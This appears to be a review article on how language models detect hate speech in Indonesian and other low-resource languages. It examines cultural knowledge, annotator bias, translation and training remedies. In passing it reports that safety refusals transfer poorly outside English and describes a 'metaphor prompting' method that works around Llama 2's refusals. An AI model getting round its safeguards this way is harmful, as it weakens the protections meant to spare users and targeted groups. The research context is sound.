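Qwen was far ahead in maths but scored lower on both quizzes than Sarashina, a model about a tenth of its size. Extra Japanese training raised Llama's maths score by 7 points and its quiz scores by 28 and 38. Across all the models, maths scores rose with total training computation, while quiz scores rose with the computation used for Japanese. Both trends are loose, and Japanese is not a low-resource language. But if Indonesian follows the same pattern, then as English-centred models grow, their ability to read Indonesian posts will improve faster than their knowledge of Indonesia.

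*Bias Algoritma dan Kegagalan Pragmatik AI dalam Mengidentifikasi Ujaran Kebencian* (Azida, Marwa and colleagues, 2026), a small study from Universitas Gadjah Mada, looked at this kind of knowledge in Indonesian. The researchers collected eight posts from X and TikTok about the rupiah's exchange rate and the president's reported remark that villagers do not live on dollars. They gave Claude each post with the same instructions to look for indirect hate speech, cynicism or political satire.

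Claude recognised all eight posts as satire, sarcasm or cynicism, although they were in colloquial Indonesian and some mixed in English or relied on emoji. One post praised the president's clever thinking and wished him a lifetime in office.

Azida and colleagues judged six of Claude's readings accurate and two only fairly accurate. One of the two less accurate readings was of the post "untung desaku pake daun nangka gapake dolar" ("luckily my village uses jackfruit leaves, not dollars"), and the other was of a post that made the same joke about oil palm leaves. Claude recognised that the leaves stood for money but interpreted them as absurd humour. The researchers think the leaves also stand for farming villages and plantation workers whom the economy has left behind. Claude correctly interpreted a post about paying in emeralds, a currency in the game Minecraft. The researchers take this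 contrast as a sign that Claude's training text covers global internet culture better than rural Indonesia.

That is plausible, but eight posts and one model are weak evidence for it. The prompt specified what Claude should look for, and the test included no harmless posts, so it can't show whether Claude would have called anything satire. The posts targeted a president and his policies, not a protected group. Claude also labelled every post correctly. A shallow grasp of a metaphor causes a wrong label only when the label depends on understanding the metaphor, as in the Indonesian joke about people with "Javanese genes".

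English posts from other countries separate the two causes better, because the society changes while the language stays roughly the same. If a model does worse on English posts from Nairobi than on posts from Chicago, a shortage of English text cannot be the reason. The results from HateDay's country samples are mixed. Once the base rate was taken into account, Aya did worse outside America, but Llama did not.

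### Safety training in English

After a model has learnt from ordinary text, its developers train it to refuse harmful requests, using mostly English examples. The model might learn from this training to treat any mention of a minority as dangerous, which would cause false alarms and refusals. Or the training might not carry over to other languages, so the model would miss hate speech that it would catch in English.

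Llama 3's developers tuned it for safety in eight languages, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). These include Thai and Hindi, but not Indonesian, Tagalog or Vietnamese. This tuning does not seem to matter a great deal for labelling hate speech. The small Llama model in *SEAHateCheck* did better in Thai than in Indonesian or Tagalog, but it did better in Vietnamese than in Thai.

There is clear evidence that models' safe handling of requests carries over poorly from English to other languages. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), four models gave unsafe answers more often in every other language tested than in English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested three open models in 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, but only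 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Swahili and Sinhala. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were not refusing text indiscriminately because it was unfamiliar.

These results suggest that English safety training is more likely to make models miss hate speech than raise false alarms. The evidence is indirect, though, because answering a request is a different task from judging someone else's post. A direct test would compare a model's labels before and after safety training, both in English and in a language the training left out.

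### How models represent toxicity internally

Researchers can also look inside open models to see whether they respond to toxic text in the same way in different languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method scores each feature by how much more often it responds to toxic posts than to clean ones:

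Feature score = share of toxic posts that activate it − share of clean posts that activate it

A feature that responds to 80% of toxic posts and 5% of clean ones would score 0.75. The detector combines a handful of the highest-scoring features and flags a post if any of them is active. In English, this simple rule reached an F1 above 0.90 on new posts.

The researchers repeated the search in 13 languages with two Qwen3 models. The features overlapped most between European languages and in the models' middle layers. Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic and Chinese, and Amharic was especially hard. The larger model did better. Qwen3 therefore seems to have a partly shared representation of toxicity that weakens with distance from English. Amharic differs from English in script, grammar and amount of training text, so it is unclear from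 this result which of these makes it hard.

Other studies also find shared components, but mostly in well-resourced languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) identified 36 neurons (single units of the network) in one multilingual model, and turning them down made its output less toxic in 17 languages. *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to "aggressive" text in all seven languages it studied, none of them low-resource. The aggressive texts came from a set of hazardous questions, and translation software produced the non-English versions, which may make the languages look more alike than they would in real posts.

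The study most relevant to Southeast Asia covers stereotypes rather than hateful posts. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) located the 500 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in each of four languages. English and Chinese tended to share more of these neurons than English and Filipino did. This fits the idea that models process languages with less training data through partly separate neurons, which training in English affects less.

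Even a shared representation helps only if it influences the model's answer. Aziz and colleagues found that models often represented a request in a low-resource language as harmful but answered it anyway. They measured how strongly each request activated a pattern associated with harm in high-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But scores were lower overall in low-resource languages, so fewer harmful requests reached the level associated with refusal. Suppose that level is 5, and harmful and harmless requests score about 8 and 2 in English but about 4 and 0 in Swahili. The model would still separate the two Swahili requests, but it would refuse neither.

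*Minionese* (2026), however, found that the separation itself weakens in languages with fewer resources, and that in the lowest-resource group models sometimes fail to detect harm at all.

If the same downward shift affected the labelling of posts, a model would miss a lot of hate but raise few false alarms. GPT-4o's answers on the Ethiopian comments do not fit this pattern, because it flagged hateful and harmless Amharic comments equally often. A model that separated the two internally should have flagged a larger share of the hateful ones, so in this test either GPT-4o did not recognise the hate or the labels were unreliable.

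## Whose view of hate speech do the models follow, and who bears their errors?

On the same English posts, GPT-4 agreed with American annotators about 81% of the time and with Singaporean annotators about 75%. Telling a model which country's or person's view to adopt has not reliably closed such gaps. The best-known Indonesian result to the contrary, a gain of 0.47 in macro-F1 on one topic, depends on one person's labels.

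### Two kinds of bias

A detector has an annotator bias if its labels match those of people from one country or group more closely than those of people from another. To measure this, researchers need both groups to label the same posts so they can compare the detector's agreement with each.

A detector has target bias if it makes more mistakes on posts about one group than on posts about another. To measure this, researchers sort posts by the group they are about and calculate the false-alarm rate and the miss rate (the share of hateful posts the detector doesn't flag) for each group.

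Either bias can occur without the other. Suppose Muslim and Christian annotators both flag insults to the Ahmadiyya, and a model misses most of these insults because it never learned the words. The model then agrees equally well with both groups of annotators but detects hate speech against the Ahmadiyya poorly.

### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts labelled by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American dataset and collected the remaining 600 from Reddit and YouTube, using keywords suggested by people in the other four countries. Five people in each country labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

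All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, but individuals disagree a lot regardless of nationality. When the researchers ignored nationality and drew two random groups of five labels for each post, the groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Two countries agreed on 78.8% on average, so nationality added only about two points of disagreement. It mattered more for some pairs, with Australia and Britain agreeing on 83.7% of posts and Singapore and South Africa on 74.0%. Some of that difference may come from recruitment, because the Singaporean annotators came from a different crowdsourcing platform than the Australians, Britons and South Africans.

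The table shows how often two models matched each country's labels, in percent. The middle column gives the results for a prompt that asked whether the post was hateful in that country.

| Labels from | GPT-4 | GPT-4, country named | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| Britain | 79.7 | 79.7 | 72.5 |
| South Africa | 78.0 | 77.4 | 69.3 |
| Australia | 78.0 | 78.0 | 72.4 |
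| Singapore | 74.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 |

GPT-4 matched South African labels as well as Australian ones, and GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels better than American ones, so the figures support a narrower claim than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the GPT models lean towards America, Britain and Australia. GPT-4 does seem to match Singaporean labels less well than American ones, and noisier labels in Singapore do not fully explain the gap. Even on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels but 87.1% of the Singaporean ones.

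GPT-4 also did worse on the posts collected outside the United States. Its accuracy against South African labels was 80.6% on the mostly American posts and 73.8% on the others. Those other posts were probably harder to classify, since annotators from different countries also agreed less on them. GPT-4 may also have seen the older American dataset in training.

### Gender, race and education

Newer models show gaps of a similar size between groups of annotators, but not always in the same direction. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with annotators on four datasets that covered toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. They agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness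 and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their gender, race or education did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with language models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. This is reasonable for the broad groups they tested, but "non-white" combines people whose views may differ in opposite directions, and they did not compare countries. Their 5% is also close to the six-point gap that Lee and colleagues call cultural bias, so the two teams' disagreement is partly about how large a gap must be to matter.

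In IndoDiscourse, Susanto and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o's toxicity labels agreed with those of different groups of Indonesian annotators. Agreement (AC1) was highest with non-indigenous annotators (0.75), residents of Greater Jakarta (0.75) and non-Muslims (0.74). The paper lists only the top group in each category, so the size of the gaps is unknown, and the figures don't establish that GPT-4o's labels reflect how minorities in the capital view hate speech. The three results also depend partly on the same people, since all four non-indigenous annotators live in Greater Jakarta and three of them are not Muslim, according to the public annotator table on Hugging Face.

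A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o may match consistent annotators better, whatever their views. In eight of the nine categories, it agreed most with the group whose members agreed most with each other. It may instead match people who rarely flag anything, since AC1 tends to be high when the model and the annotators both mostly answer no.

### Naming a country or a persona

When Lee and colleagues named the country in the prompt, GPT-4 changed 6.5% to 8% of its labels but did not match any country's labels more closely.

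Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, got a more positive result on the same posts by changing the prompt. They told the model where each post came from but did not ask whether it was hateful there. The labels from Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, then matched those of annotators in all five countries more closely. GPT-3.5's labels still matched those of Western annotators more closely than those of annotators in Singapore and South Africa. Saying where a post comes from helps a model interpret its words, while asking whether it is hateful in Singapore requires knowledge of Singaporean norms.

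Naming the language of the post also raised GPT-3.5's agreement with human labels in Arabic, French, German and Hindi. But Masud and colleagues multiply each score by the share of replies that contained a usable label:

Adjusted score = (1 − unusable replies / all replies) × score

A cue can therefore raise the adjusted score just by making the model answer in the right format, and this effect could be large. With the whole prompt in Arabic and no cue, 222 of GPT-3.5's 500 replies were unusable. Its adjusted kappa was 0.14, but on the usable replies alone it works out at about 0.25. In Hindi the adjusted kappa was 0.018, barely above chance.

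Some prompts go beyond naming a country and give the model a persona. With the instruction "Suppose you are a person who is" followed by a trait, GPT-3.5 labelled 46% of the CREHate posts hateful as a man, 54% as a woman and 58% as a non-binary person. It labelled 56% hateful as a white person and 64% as a Black person. Human annotators, by majority vote, labelled 45% hateful.

Masud and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers with the majority label, not with labels from people who had the trait, so these differences do not show that GPT-3.5 can represent the groups. Its answers may only reflect a stereotype that minorities take offence more easily. The pattern also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt stated that a person with the trait had called the post non-hateful, GPT-3.5 flagged more posts for a man (44%) than for a woman (35%). Flan-T5 flagged at most 3% in that condition,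 whoever the person was, so it mostly copied the label in the prompt. Masud and colleagues advise against using personas as substitutes for annotators.

They found a similar weakness when they added invented statistics on how many annotators had called a post hateful. The models' labels shifted with the percentages. If a platform put real user reports in the prompt, an organised campaign could get a minority's posts removed by mass-reporting them.

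Despite its title, *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (2025) does not test such cues. Three small models had to guess where comments came from. The comments had been translated into English, which removes many clues to their origin. The highest number of correct locations was 63, out of 265 hateful comments that the model had detected. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that none of the three models labelled any harmless comment correctly. This points to a scoring error, so the results deserve little weight.

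### Telling GPT-3.5 who the annotator was

The most striking claim for demographic cues comes from IndoToxic2024. The dataset keeps each annotator's label separately, so Susanto and colleagues could ask a model to predict how a particular annotator had labelled a text. They knew ten facts about each annotator, including religion, ethnicity, place of residence, education and political leaning. They ran each model under twelve conditions, with none of these facts, with all ten, and with each one alone.

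GPT-3.5's macro-F1 was 0.627 without information about the annotators and rose in every condition that included some. The largest highlighted gain came from adding the annotators' place of residence. Macro-F1 rose by 0.47 on posts about Rohingya refugees for annotators in Medan, a city in Sumatra, and by 0.2 on posts about disabled people for annotators in Makassar.

The researchers infer that GPT-3.5 "inherently understands the cultural and value differences" between people. They suggest that its training text included articles about Rohingya refugees arriving in Medan. For Makassar, they point to recommendations on disability from an ASEAN meeting there.

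There is very little data to support this explanation. The annotator table lists only one person in Medan and one in Makassar, so the "Medan" result shows how well GPT-3.5 predicted one person's answers. Macro-F1 can also change sharply in a small set. Suppose an annotator read 20 posts about Rohingya refugees and called one of them hateful. A model that flags nothing gets a macro-F1 of 0.49, and a model that flags only that post gets 1.0, so changing one answer raises the score by 0.51. Susanto and colleagues tried many combinations of place and topic, and the largest gain among many small sets is likely to be partly luck.

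The topics are also approximate, because the researchers assigned them by keyword. The Rohingya topic includes any post with "pengungsi" (refugee) or "imigran" (immigrant), and during the war in Gaza many such posts were presumably about Palestinians. The disability topic includes posts with "gila" (crazy) and "idiot", which people mostly use to insult politicians and each other.

The improvement in all conditions is harder to attribute to luck, but it doesn't require cultural understanding, since even adding the annotator's job status helped. The prompt asked about hate speech while the labels recorded toxicity, so any added text that made GPT-3.5 flag more rude posts could have raised its score. A simple control would be to tell the model something false, such as that the annotator in Medan lives in Surabaya, but none of the twelve conditions did this. If false information raised the score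 as much, the content of the cue would not matter.

The same information lowered the score of IndoBERTweet, the fine-tuned encoder, while the topic of the post raised it.

| Added to the post | IndoBERTweet's macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.718 |
| Facts about the annotator | 0.672 |
| Topic | 0.755 |
| Both | 0.709 |

Susanto and colleagues think that the facts about annotators split the training data into groups too small to learn from. Ahmadiyya annotators, for example, supplied only 346 labels. The gain from adding the topic is more surprising, because the post already contains the keywords that determine it. Stating the target separately probably made it easier for the encoder to find.

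### The result reverses in the follow-up

A year later, the same team repeated the experiment on IndoDiscourse with more annotators and a newer language model, and got nearly the opposite result. The table shows macro-F1 for toxicity.

| Facts about the annotator | GPT-4o-mini | IndoBERTweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 0.405 |
| Whether disabled | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Whether LGBTQ+ | 0.790 | 0.756 |
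| Ethnicity, residence and religion | 0.797 | 0.806 |

GPT-4o-mini hardly responded. If GPT-3.5's gain had come from knowledge of Indonesian society, a newer model from the same company should have benefited too. The three facts together did make GPT-4o-mini stricter. It caught 83% of the toxic entries instead of 75%, and the published figures imply that its false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 21%.

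The encoder's large apparent gain from demographic facts is misleading, because its score without them comes from a model that flagged nothing. Training seems to have failed in that case, since the same encoder had a macro-F1 of 0.791 on majority labels. Adding whether the annotator is LGBTQ+ raised the score to 0.756, even though this fact is almost useless for predicting labels because only one of the 29 annotators is LGBTQ+. The rise from 0.756 to 0.806 is therefore a fairer estimate of what the useful facts add.

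Even that step may not reflect shared views within a group. In the public table, ethnicity, place of residence and religion together uniquely identify 25 of the 29 annotators, so the encoder could have learned how strict each person was. That would not help it predict the labels of someone else from the same group.

### The two errors harm people differently

When a detector misses hate speech, the post stays online. Susanto and colleagues cite research that links online toxicity to self-censorship among minorities, so one post can silence people who never reply to it. A false alarm silences people directly by removing legitimate posts, such as a young Chinese Indonesian's joke about being "chindo" or a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. Members of a group probably write about it more than others do, so they also have more posts about it wrongly removed.

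An overall score can hide which harm a group suffers. In this invented example, a detector labels 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts about each of two groups:

| Posts about | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 20 | 85% |
| Group B | 25 | 5 | 85% |

Group A loses four times as many harmless posts as group B, while group B faces two and a half times as many attacks. Lowering the threshold for flagging posts would protect B from more attacks but remove more of A's harmless posts, so a platform that wanted to treat the groups alike might need a different threshold for each.

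The Indonesian experiments do not show which groups have more attacks on them missed and which have more of their own posts wrongly deleted. Susanto and colleagues report changes in F1 by topic, and F1 combines the two errors. A fall in F1 on posts about the Shia could mean more missed attacks or more deleted posts by Shia users. Functional tests could separate the errors, because they change only the group's name in a template, so any difference in the answers must come from that name.

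In a related test, models differed in which groups they associated with hate. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) had models fill in the blank in hateful English sentences. Mistral named only racial groups, while SEA-LION named almost only groups defined by gender. The test did not measure errors in detecting hate speech.

### Whose standard should a detector follow?

Whether a label counts as an error depends on whose judgement is treated as correct. Researchers usually use the majority's, which is inexpensive to collect and doesn't openly favour any group. But hate speech often targets minorities, whom a majority can outvote. One CREHate post complains about Malays' "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British majorities called it hateful, but the Singaporean majority did not. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnic Chinese, so the Singaporean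 label may not reflect how Malays there see the post. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such differences within a country.

The alternative is to follow the group under attack, which knows the insults best and suffers the consequences. Susanto and colleagues argue that detectors should focus on protecting vulnerable minorities, and their codebook classes speech as harmless if the recipient does not consider it hateful. Annotators can rarely ask the recipient, so they have to guess. A few annotators also cannot speak for a whole group, and following their judgement does not always protect it. Only the three Christian annotators called the post about Gaza hate speech, and a detector that followed them would delete a text that draws attention to the persecution of Christians.

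National law has a legitimacy that platforms and panels of annotators lack, and platforms have to obey it anyway. However, it can permit a lot of abuse, as in the United States, and it can work against minorities. The Indonesian government has barred the Ahmadiyya from spreading their teachings since 2008, so a detector that followed official policy closely might flag Ahmadis' own posts.

One global rule would protect people whose own government does not, and it would treat the same attack alike everywhere. The usual objection is that a word's meaning can differ between countries, as in Tonneau and colleagues' example of "Paki" in Britain and Pakistan. This is a good argument against a global list of banned words but a weaker one against a global rule, because "no ethnic slurs" can apply in both countries if someone who knows each country decides whether the word is a slur there.

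The disagreements in CREHate give this approach some support. Two of the researchers examined 400 posts on which the countries' labels differed. They attributed 37.5% of the disagreement to subjectivity, such as personal bias or different attitudes to swearing, and 44.3% to ambiguity, especially sarcasm. Most of the rest came from missing information. Their judgements are rough (their initial kappa was 0.56), but they suggest that people often disagree about what a post means, not only about what a platform should allow. Local readers can help interpret posts without a separate rule for each country. Naming the country in the prompt is a poor substitute for a local reader, since it did not bring GPT-4's labels any closer to those of Singaporean annotators.

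## What improves detection when labelled data is scarce?

The best-supported approach is to have native speakers label a small, varied set of posts for training. The first 200 or so bring most of the benefit. Translation, elaborate prompts and labels generated by a language model require few or no training labels from native speakers, but the evidence for them is thinner or comes from well-resourced languages such as German. Native speakers still need to label test posts to check whether any of these methods worked.

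| Remedy | Measured effect | Main drawback | Native-speaker labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into English, then label | Best of 14 prompts in one of eight languages | Softened slurs, lost wordplay | None |
| Put examples in the prompt | Gain of 9 points for GPT-4o in African languages, loss for GPT-3.5 in Indonesian | Hard to predict | About 5 to 20 |
| Train an encoder on English, then on local posts | With 20 local posts, 0.05 to 0.23 macro-F1 more than without English; almost no difference with 2,000 | Poor results on topics the local posts lack | 20 to a few hundred |
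| Train a large model on English only | Some gains from light training, losses from heavy training | Missed local slurs | None |
| Add posts written by a model | Gain on Indonesian tweets | Unreliable labels, little new slang | A starting set |
| Let a model label real posts | Between 0.02 worse and 0.05 better than human labels in German | Inherited errors | None |

### Translating posts into English

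A system can translate a post into English and label the translation. Separate software can do the translating, or the language model can do both jobs. Slator's *Chain-of-Translation Prompting for Low Resource Languages* describes using a single prompt to have the model translate a text into a language it handles better and then perform the task on the translation.

This approach is attractive because the model works in its best language. In *Better to Ask in English*, Dey, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this advantage for models of the time. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 87% in English, 72% in Hindi, 69% in Bangla and 65% in Urdu. Llama 2 scored 59% in English and between 36% and 39% in the other three, barely above chance.

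Dey and colleagues translated the instructions, not the texts, and did not test hate speech detection. Later papers, including *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, therefore overstate the study's findings when they cite it as evidence that translating texts into English works better than prompting in the original language. The study's English scores are closer to an upper limit for translating texts, because the Hindi and Urdu test sentences are human translations of the English ones. GPT-4 would score about 87% on perfect translations back into English, and presumably less on the output of real translation software.

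Hate speech also loses more in translation than ordinary sentences do. For example, "people with Javanese genes" is an accurate translation of the Indonesian joke "Orang Dengan Gen Jawa", but it loses the insult because the English words no longer fit the abbreviation "ODGJ".

A rough formula shows when translation is worth this loss. If the model misses every post whose hostility disappears in translation, then:

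Recall after translation = recall in English × share of hateful posts that stay recognisably hateful

On the Ethiopian video comments, GPT-4o caught 86% of the hateful comments in English and 21% in Amharic. If half of the hateful Amharic comments were still recognisable as hateful after translation into English, and GPT-4o caught 86% of those, translation would raise recall from 21% to 43%. But if a model already catches 80% in the original language, 93% of the hateful posts would have to remain recognisable for translation to match that. Translation is therefore most promising for languages that the model handles badly but other software translates well, though a language with little text for training a chatbot also has little for training a translator.

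### What translation did to Urdu and Spanish insults

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* used 10,193 tweets in English, Spanish and Urdu. The researchers translated the tweets with Google Translate and gave the language models a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting). The table compares the models' macro-F1 scores with those of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that here used word frequencies.

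| Model | English | Spanish | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

These scores do not show that translation helps, because the researchers did not test the same models without it. They also translated in every direction, not only into English. Each language's test set has 2,039 tweets, a fifth of the collection, so the "Urdu" test apparently consists mostly of English and Spanish tweets translated into Urdu. The researchers also state that they trained the language models on the entire dataset, which would include the test tweets.

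The error analysis includes several insults that Google Translate softened. It turned the Spanish "hijo de puta" (son of a bitch) into "jerk", "¡Qué mierda de gente!" (roughly "What shitty people!") into "What bad people!", and a strong Urdu sexual insult into "jerk". The researchers blame translation for about a fifth of the misclassified Spanish tweets they examined. Most of these insults are toxic rather than hateful, but a translator that softens swear words will probably soften slurs too.

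Kara-Isitt and colleagues told each model to preserve a post's tone and not soften it when translating it into English. GPT-4o labelled 2.4% of posts harmless in the original but hateful or offensive in its own English translation, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 9.9%. Translation would catch those posts if they are harmful, but the study did not check whether they are. The models, especially the small open ones, also labelled some posts hateful or offensive in the original but harmless in English. GPT-4o refused to translate 23 posts.

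The choice of translator also affects the labels. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label two translations of each of 125 posts, one by Google and one by NLLB, an open translation model. The two translations got different labels for 14% to 23% of the posts, depending on which model labelled them, so it makes sense to test the translator and the detector together. Mixed-language posts need particular care because translation made detection visibly worse on them in a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues, cited by Kara-Isitt and colleagues.

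### Examples and elaborate prompts

Labelled examples in the prompt are inexpensive, but their effect varies. They helped GPT-4o in African languages and hurt GPT-3.5 in Indonesian. *From Specialization to Generalization* could not find a prompt with examples that matched its prompt without them, although its tests were in English.

Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, compared six kinds of prompt in Bengali, Hindi, German and English, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The prompts included a plain request, one with examples and one that gave the model a role. The best method, which the researchers call metaphor prompting, works around the model's safety refusals. They report that its F1 scores were similar to or higher than those of small neural networks trained on labelled posts.

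This is weak evidence that clever wording helps with low-resource languages. Llama 2 understood Bengali, Hindi and German so poorly that the researchers had it label English translations of those posts, made with Google Translate, instead of the originals. They also describe fine-tuning it on 500 texts, which may account for some of the improvement. The neural networks were older designs than BERT-style encoders and easier to beat. The Hindi scores need extra caution because about 70% of that dataset is hateful, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.82 on the hateful class.

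The method works by getting round refusals, so it helps only when a model refuses to label posts. The newer models that Reiter and colleagues tested almost never refused. Getting round refusals also doesn't help a model recognise a Bengali slur it doesn't know.

### Ready-made classifiers

A platform can also use an existing classifier, if one covers the language. Perspective covers 18 languages but not Urdu, which has some 246 million speakers, as Kara-Isitt and colleagues point out. Even covered languages may not get good results: Perspective scored low in both Indonesian and English on HateDay. The SEA-Guard filters are an option for Southeast Asia, but they detect harmful content in general rather than hate speech specifically. A ready-made classifier needs no local training labels, but its users must accept its developers' definition of what to flag.

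### English data first, then a little local data

In 2022, Röttger and colleagues tested a way to train an encoder with few labels in the target language. They fine-tuned the multilingual encoder XLM-T on 20,000 labelled English posts, then on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in the target language. The encoder learns roughly what hate speech is from the English posts, and training on the local posts adapts it to the language and the groups targeted there.

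The table shows macro-F1 on real posts, averaged over ten random samples of each size. In each pair, the first score is for an encoder fine-tuned only on local posts, and the second is for one fine-tuned on English beforehand. The last column gives the best zero-shot result from the comparison of fourteen prompts, which appears to use the same five datasets.

| Language | 20 local posts | 200 local posts | 2,000 local posts | Best of 14 prompts |
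|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Arabic | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Italian | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.76 |

English data helped most when there were only 20 local posts, raising scores by 0.15 on average. The gain fell to about 0.03 with 200 local posts and to almost nothing with 2,000. The choice of English data also mattered. The scores in the table come from using English posts that people had written to fool detectors. With 20 local posts, ordinary English tweets worked better in every language except Spanish, and raised the Arabic score to 0.61.

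Each additional local post was worth less than the one before. Röttger and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, which for Spanish with English training was:

Macro-F1 = 0.554 + 0.0363 × ln(number of local posts)

Doubling the number of labelled posts adds 0.0363 × ln 2, or about 0.025, to the score, whether the number goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. By this formula, 200 posts give a score of about 0.75, and reaching 0.80 takes roughly 870. The researchers therefore advise labelling a small set, testing the detector, and labelling more only if the results justify it. This also spares annotators from reading hateful posts that would barely improve the detector. Training 120 versions of XLM-T for one language took only about seven hours on ordinary processors.

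More local data sometimes made the encoder worse on other material. On the Hindi version of HateCheck, its macro-F1 fell from 0.57 with 20 local posts to 0.33 with 2,000. In Arabic it fell from 0.60 to 0.31, not far above the 0.23 for a detector that never flags anything. The researchers attribute this to narrow datasets. The Hindi tweets were collected using hashtags about Covid and politics, and the Arabic tweets using keywords about hostility between Islamic sects. Someone labelling 200 Indonesian posts should therefore take them from several platforms and topics, not from a single election debate.

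The last column of the table shows why the English step matters less than in 2022. With 20 local posts, the recipe beat the best prompt only in Spanish, and a prompt needs no training. This comparison favours prompting, though, because the best prompts were chosen in hindsight. The local step still helps in some languages, such as Spanish.

### English training for a large language model

*From Specialization to Generalization* is the closest test of the English training step on a large model. The researchers combined 36 English datasets into about 650,000 examples, each written as a request and an answer, and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The model's average score on English tests rose from 50.4 to 70.3, but only to 56.4 on datasets held out of training.

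In other languages, the heavily trained model generally did worse than the same model without that training, on both ordinary test sets and the translated HateCheck. It did worst in Arabic and Hindi, and on slurs.

A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset did better, roughly matching the untrained model on ordinary posts in other languages and generally beating it on HateCheck. A little English data may teach a model the task and the answer format, but training on much more may make it depend on English words to identify hate. That would fit the missed slurs, though the study did not test this explanation.

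It is unclear whether the full method works for large language models. The researchers expect that adding data in other languages would help, but they did not test this. On *SEAHateCheck*, fine-tuning open models directly on local posts had mixed effects and made most of them worse in Indonesian. The finding that a few hundred local posts bring most of the gain therefore applies to encoders and may not hold for large language models.

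### Training posts written by a model

When there are too few hateful posts to train on, a language model can generate more. An early attempt, *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023), gave the open model BLOOM a few hateful examples and had it generate others in Hindi and Vietnamese. Like Indonesian, both languages have plenty of ordinary text online but little labelled hate speech.

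Pamungkas, Purworini and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Code-Mixed Indonesian Tweets*, used a GPT model to paraphrase tweets that mix Indonesian with other languages. They added the paraphrases to the training data for several kinds of classifier, including the encoders IndoBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and report that performance improved. Researchers have tested few other remedies on mixed Indonesian posts.

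Paraphrasing needs tweets that people have already labelled, so it can enlarge a small dataset but can't replace one. It gives a classifier more ways of phrasing the same insult, which should help with informal spelling and word order, but it is less likely to add slurs that the original tweets lack. A paraphrase can also change the meaning enough to make the old label wrong. Labels are unreliable for sentences that a model writes from scratch too, as *SEAHateCheck* showed with tests written by SEA-LION. It is sensible to have a native speaker check a sample of the new posts, which takes much less time than labelling a full dataset.

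### Labels written by a model

Real posts are usually easy to collect, but labelling them costs money. A large model can label thousands of posts once, and a small encoder trained on those labels can then classify new posts at much lower cost.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with human labelling. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a Llama model to pick out 25,974 about immigration. The task was to detect hostility towards immigrants, including stereotypes, calls for deportation and blame for social problems. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, and GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection for $28. The table gives the macro-F1 of four encoders, tested on comments that at least three people had labelled.

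| Encoder | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
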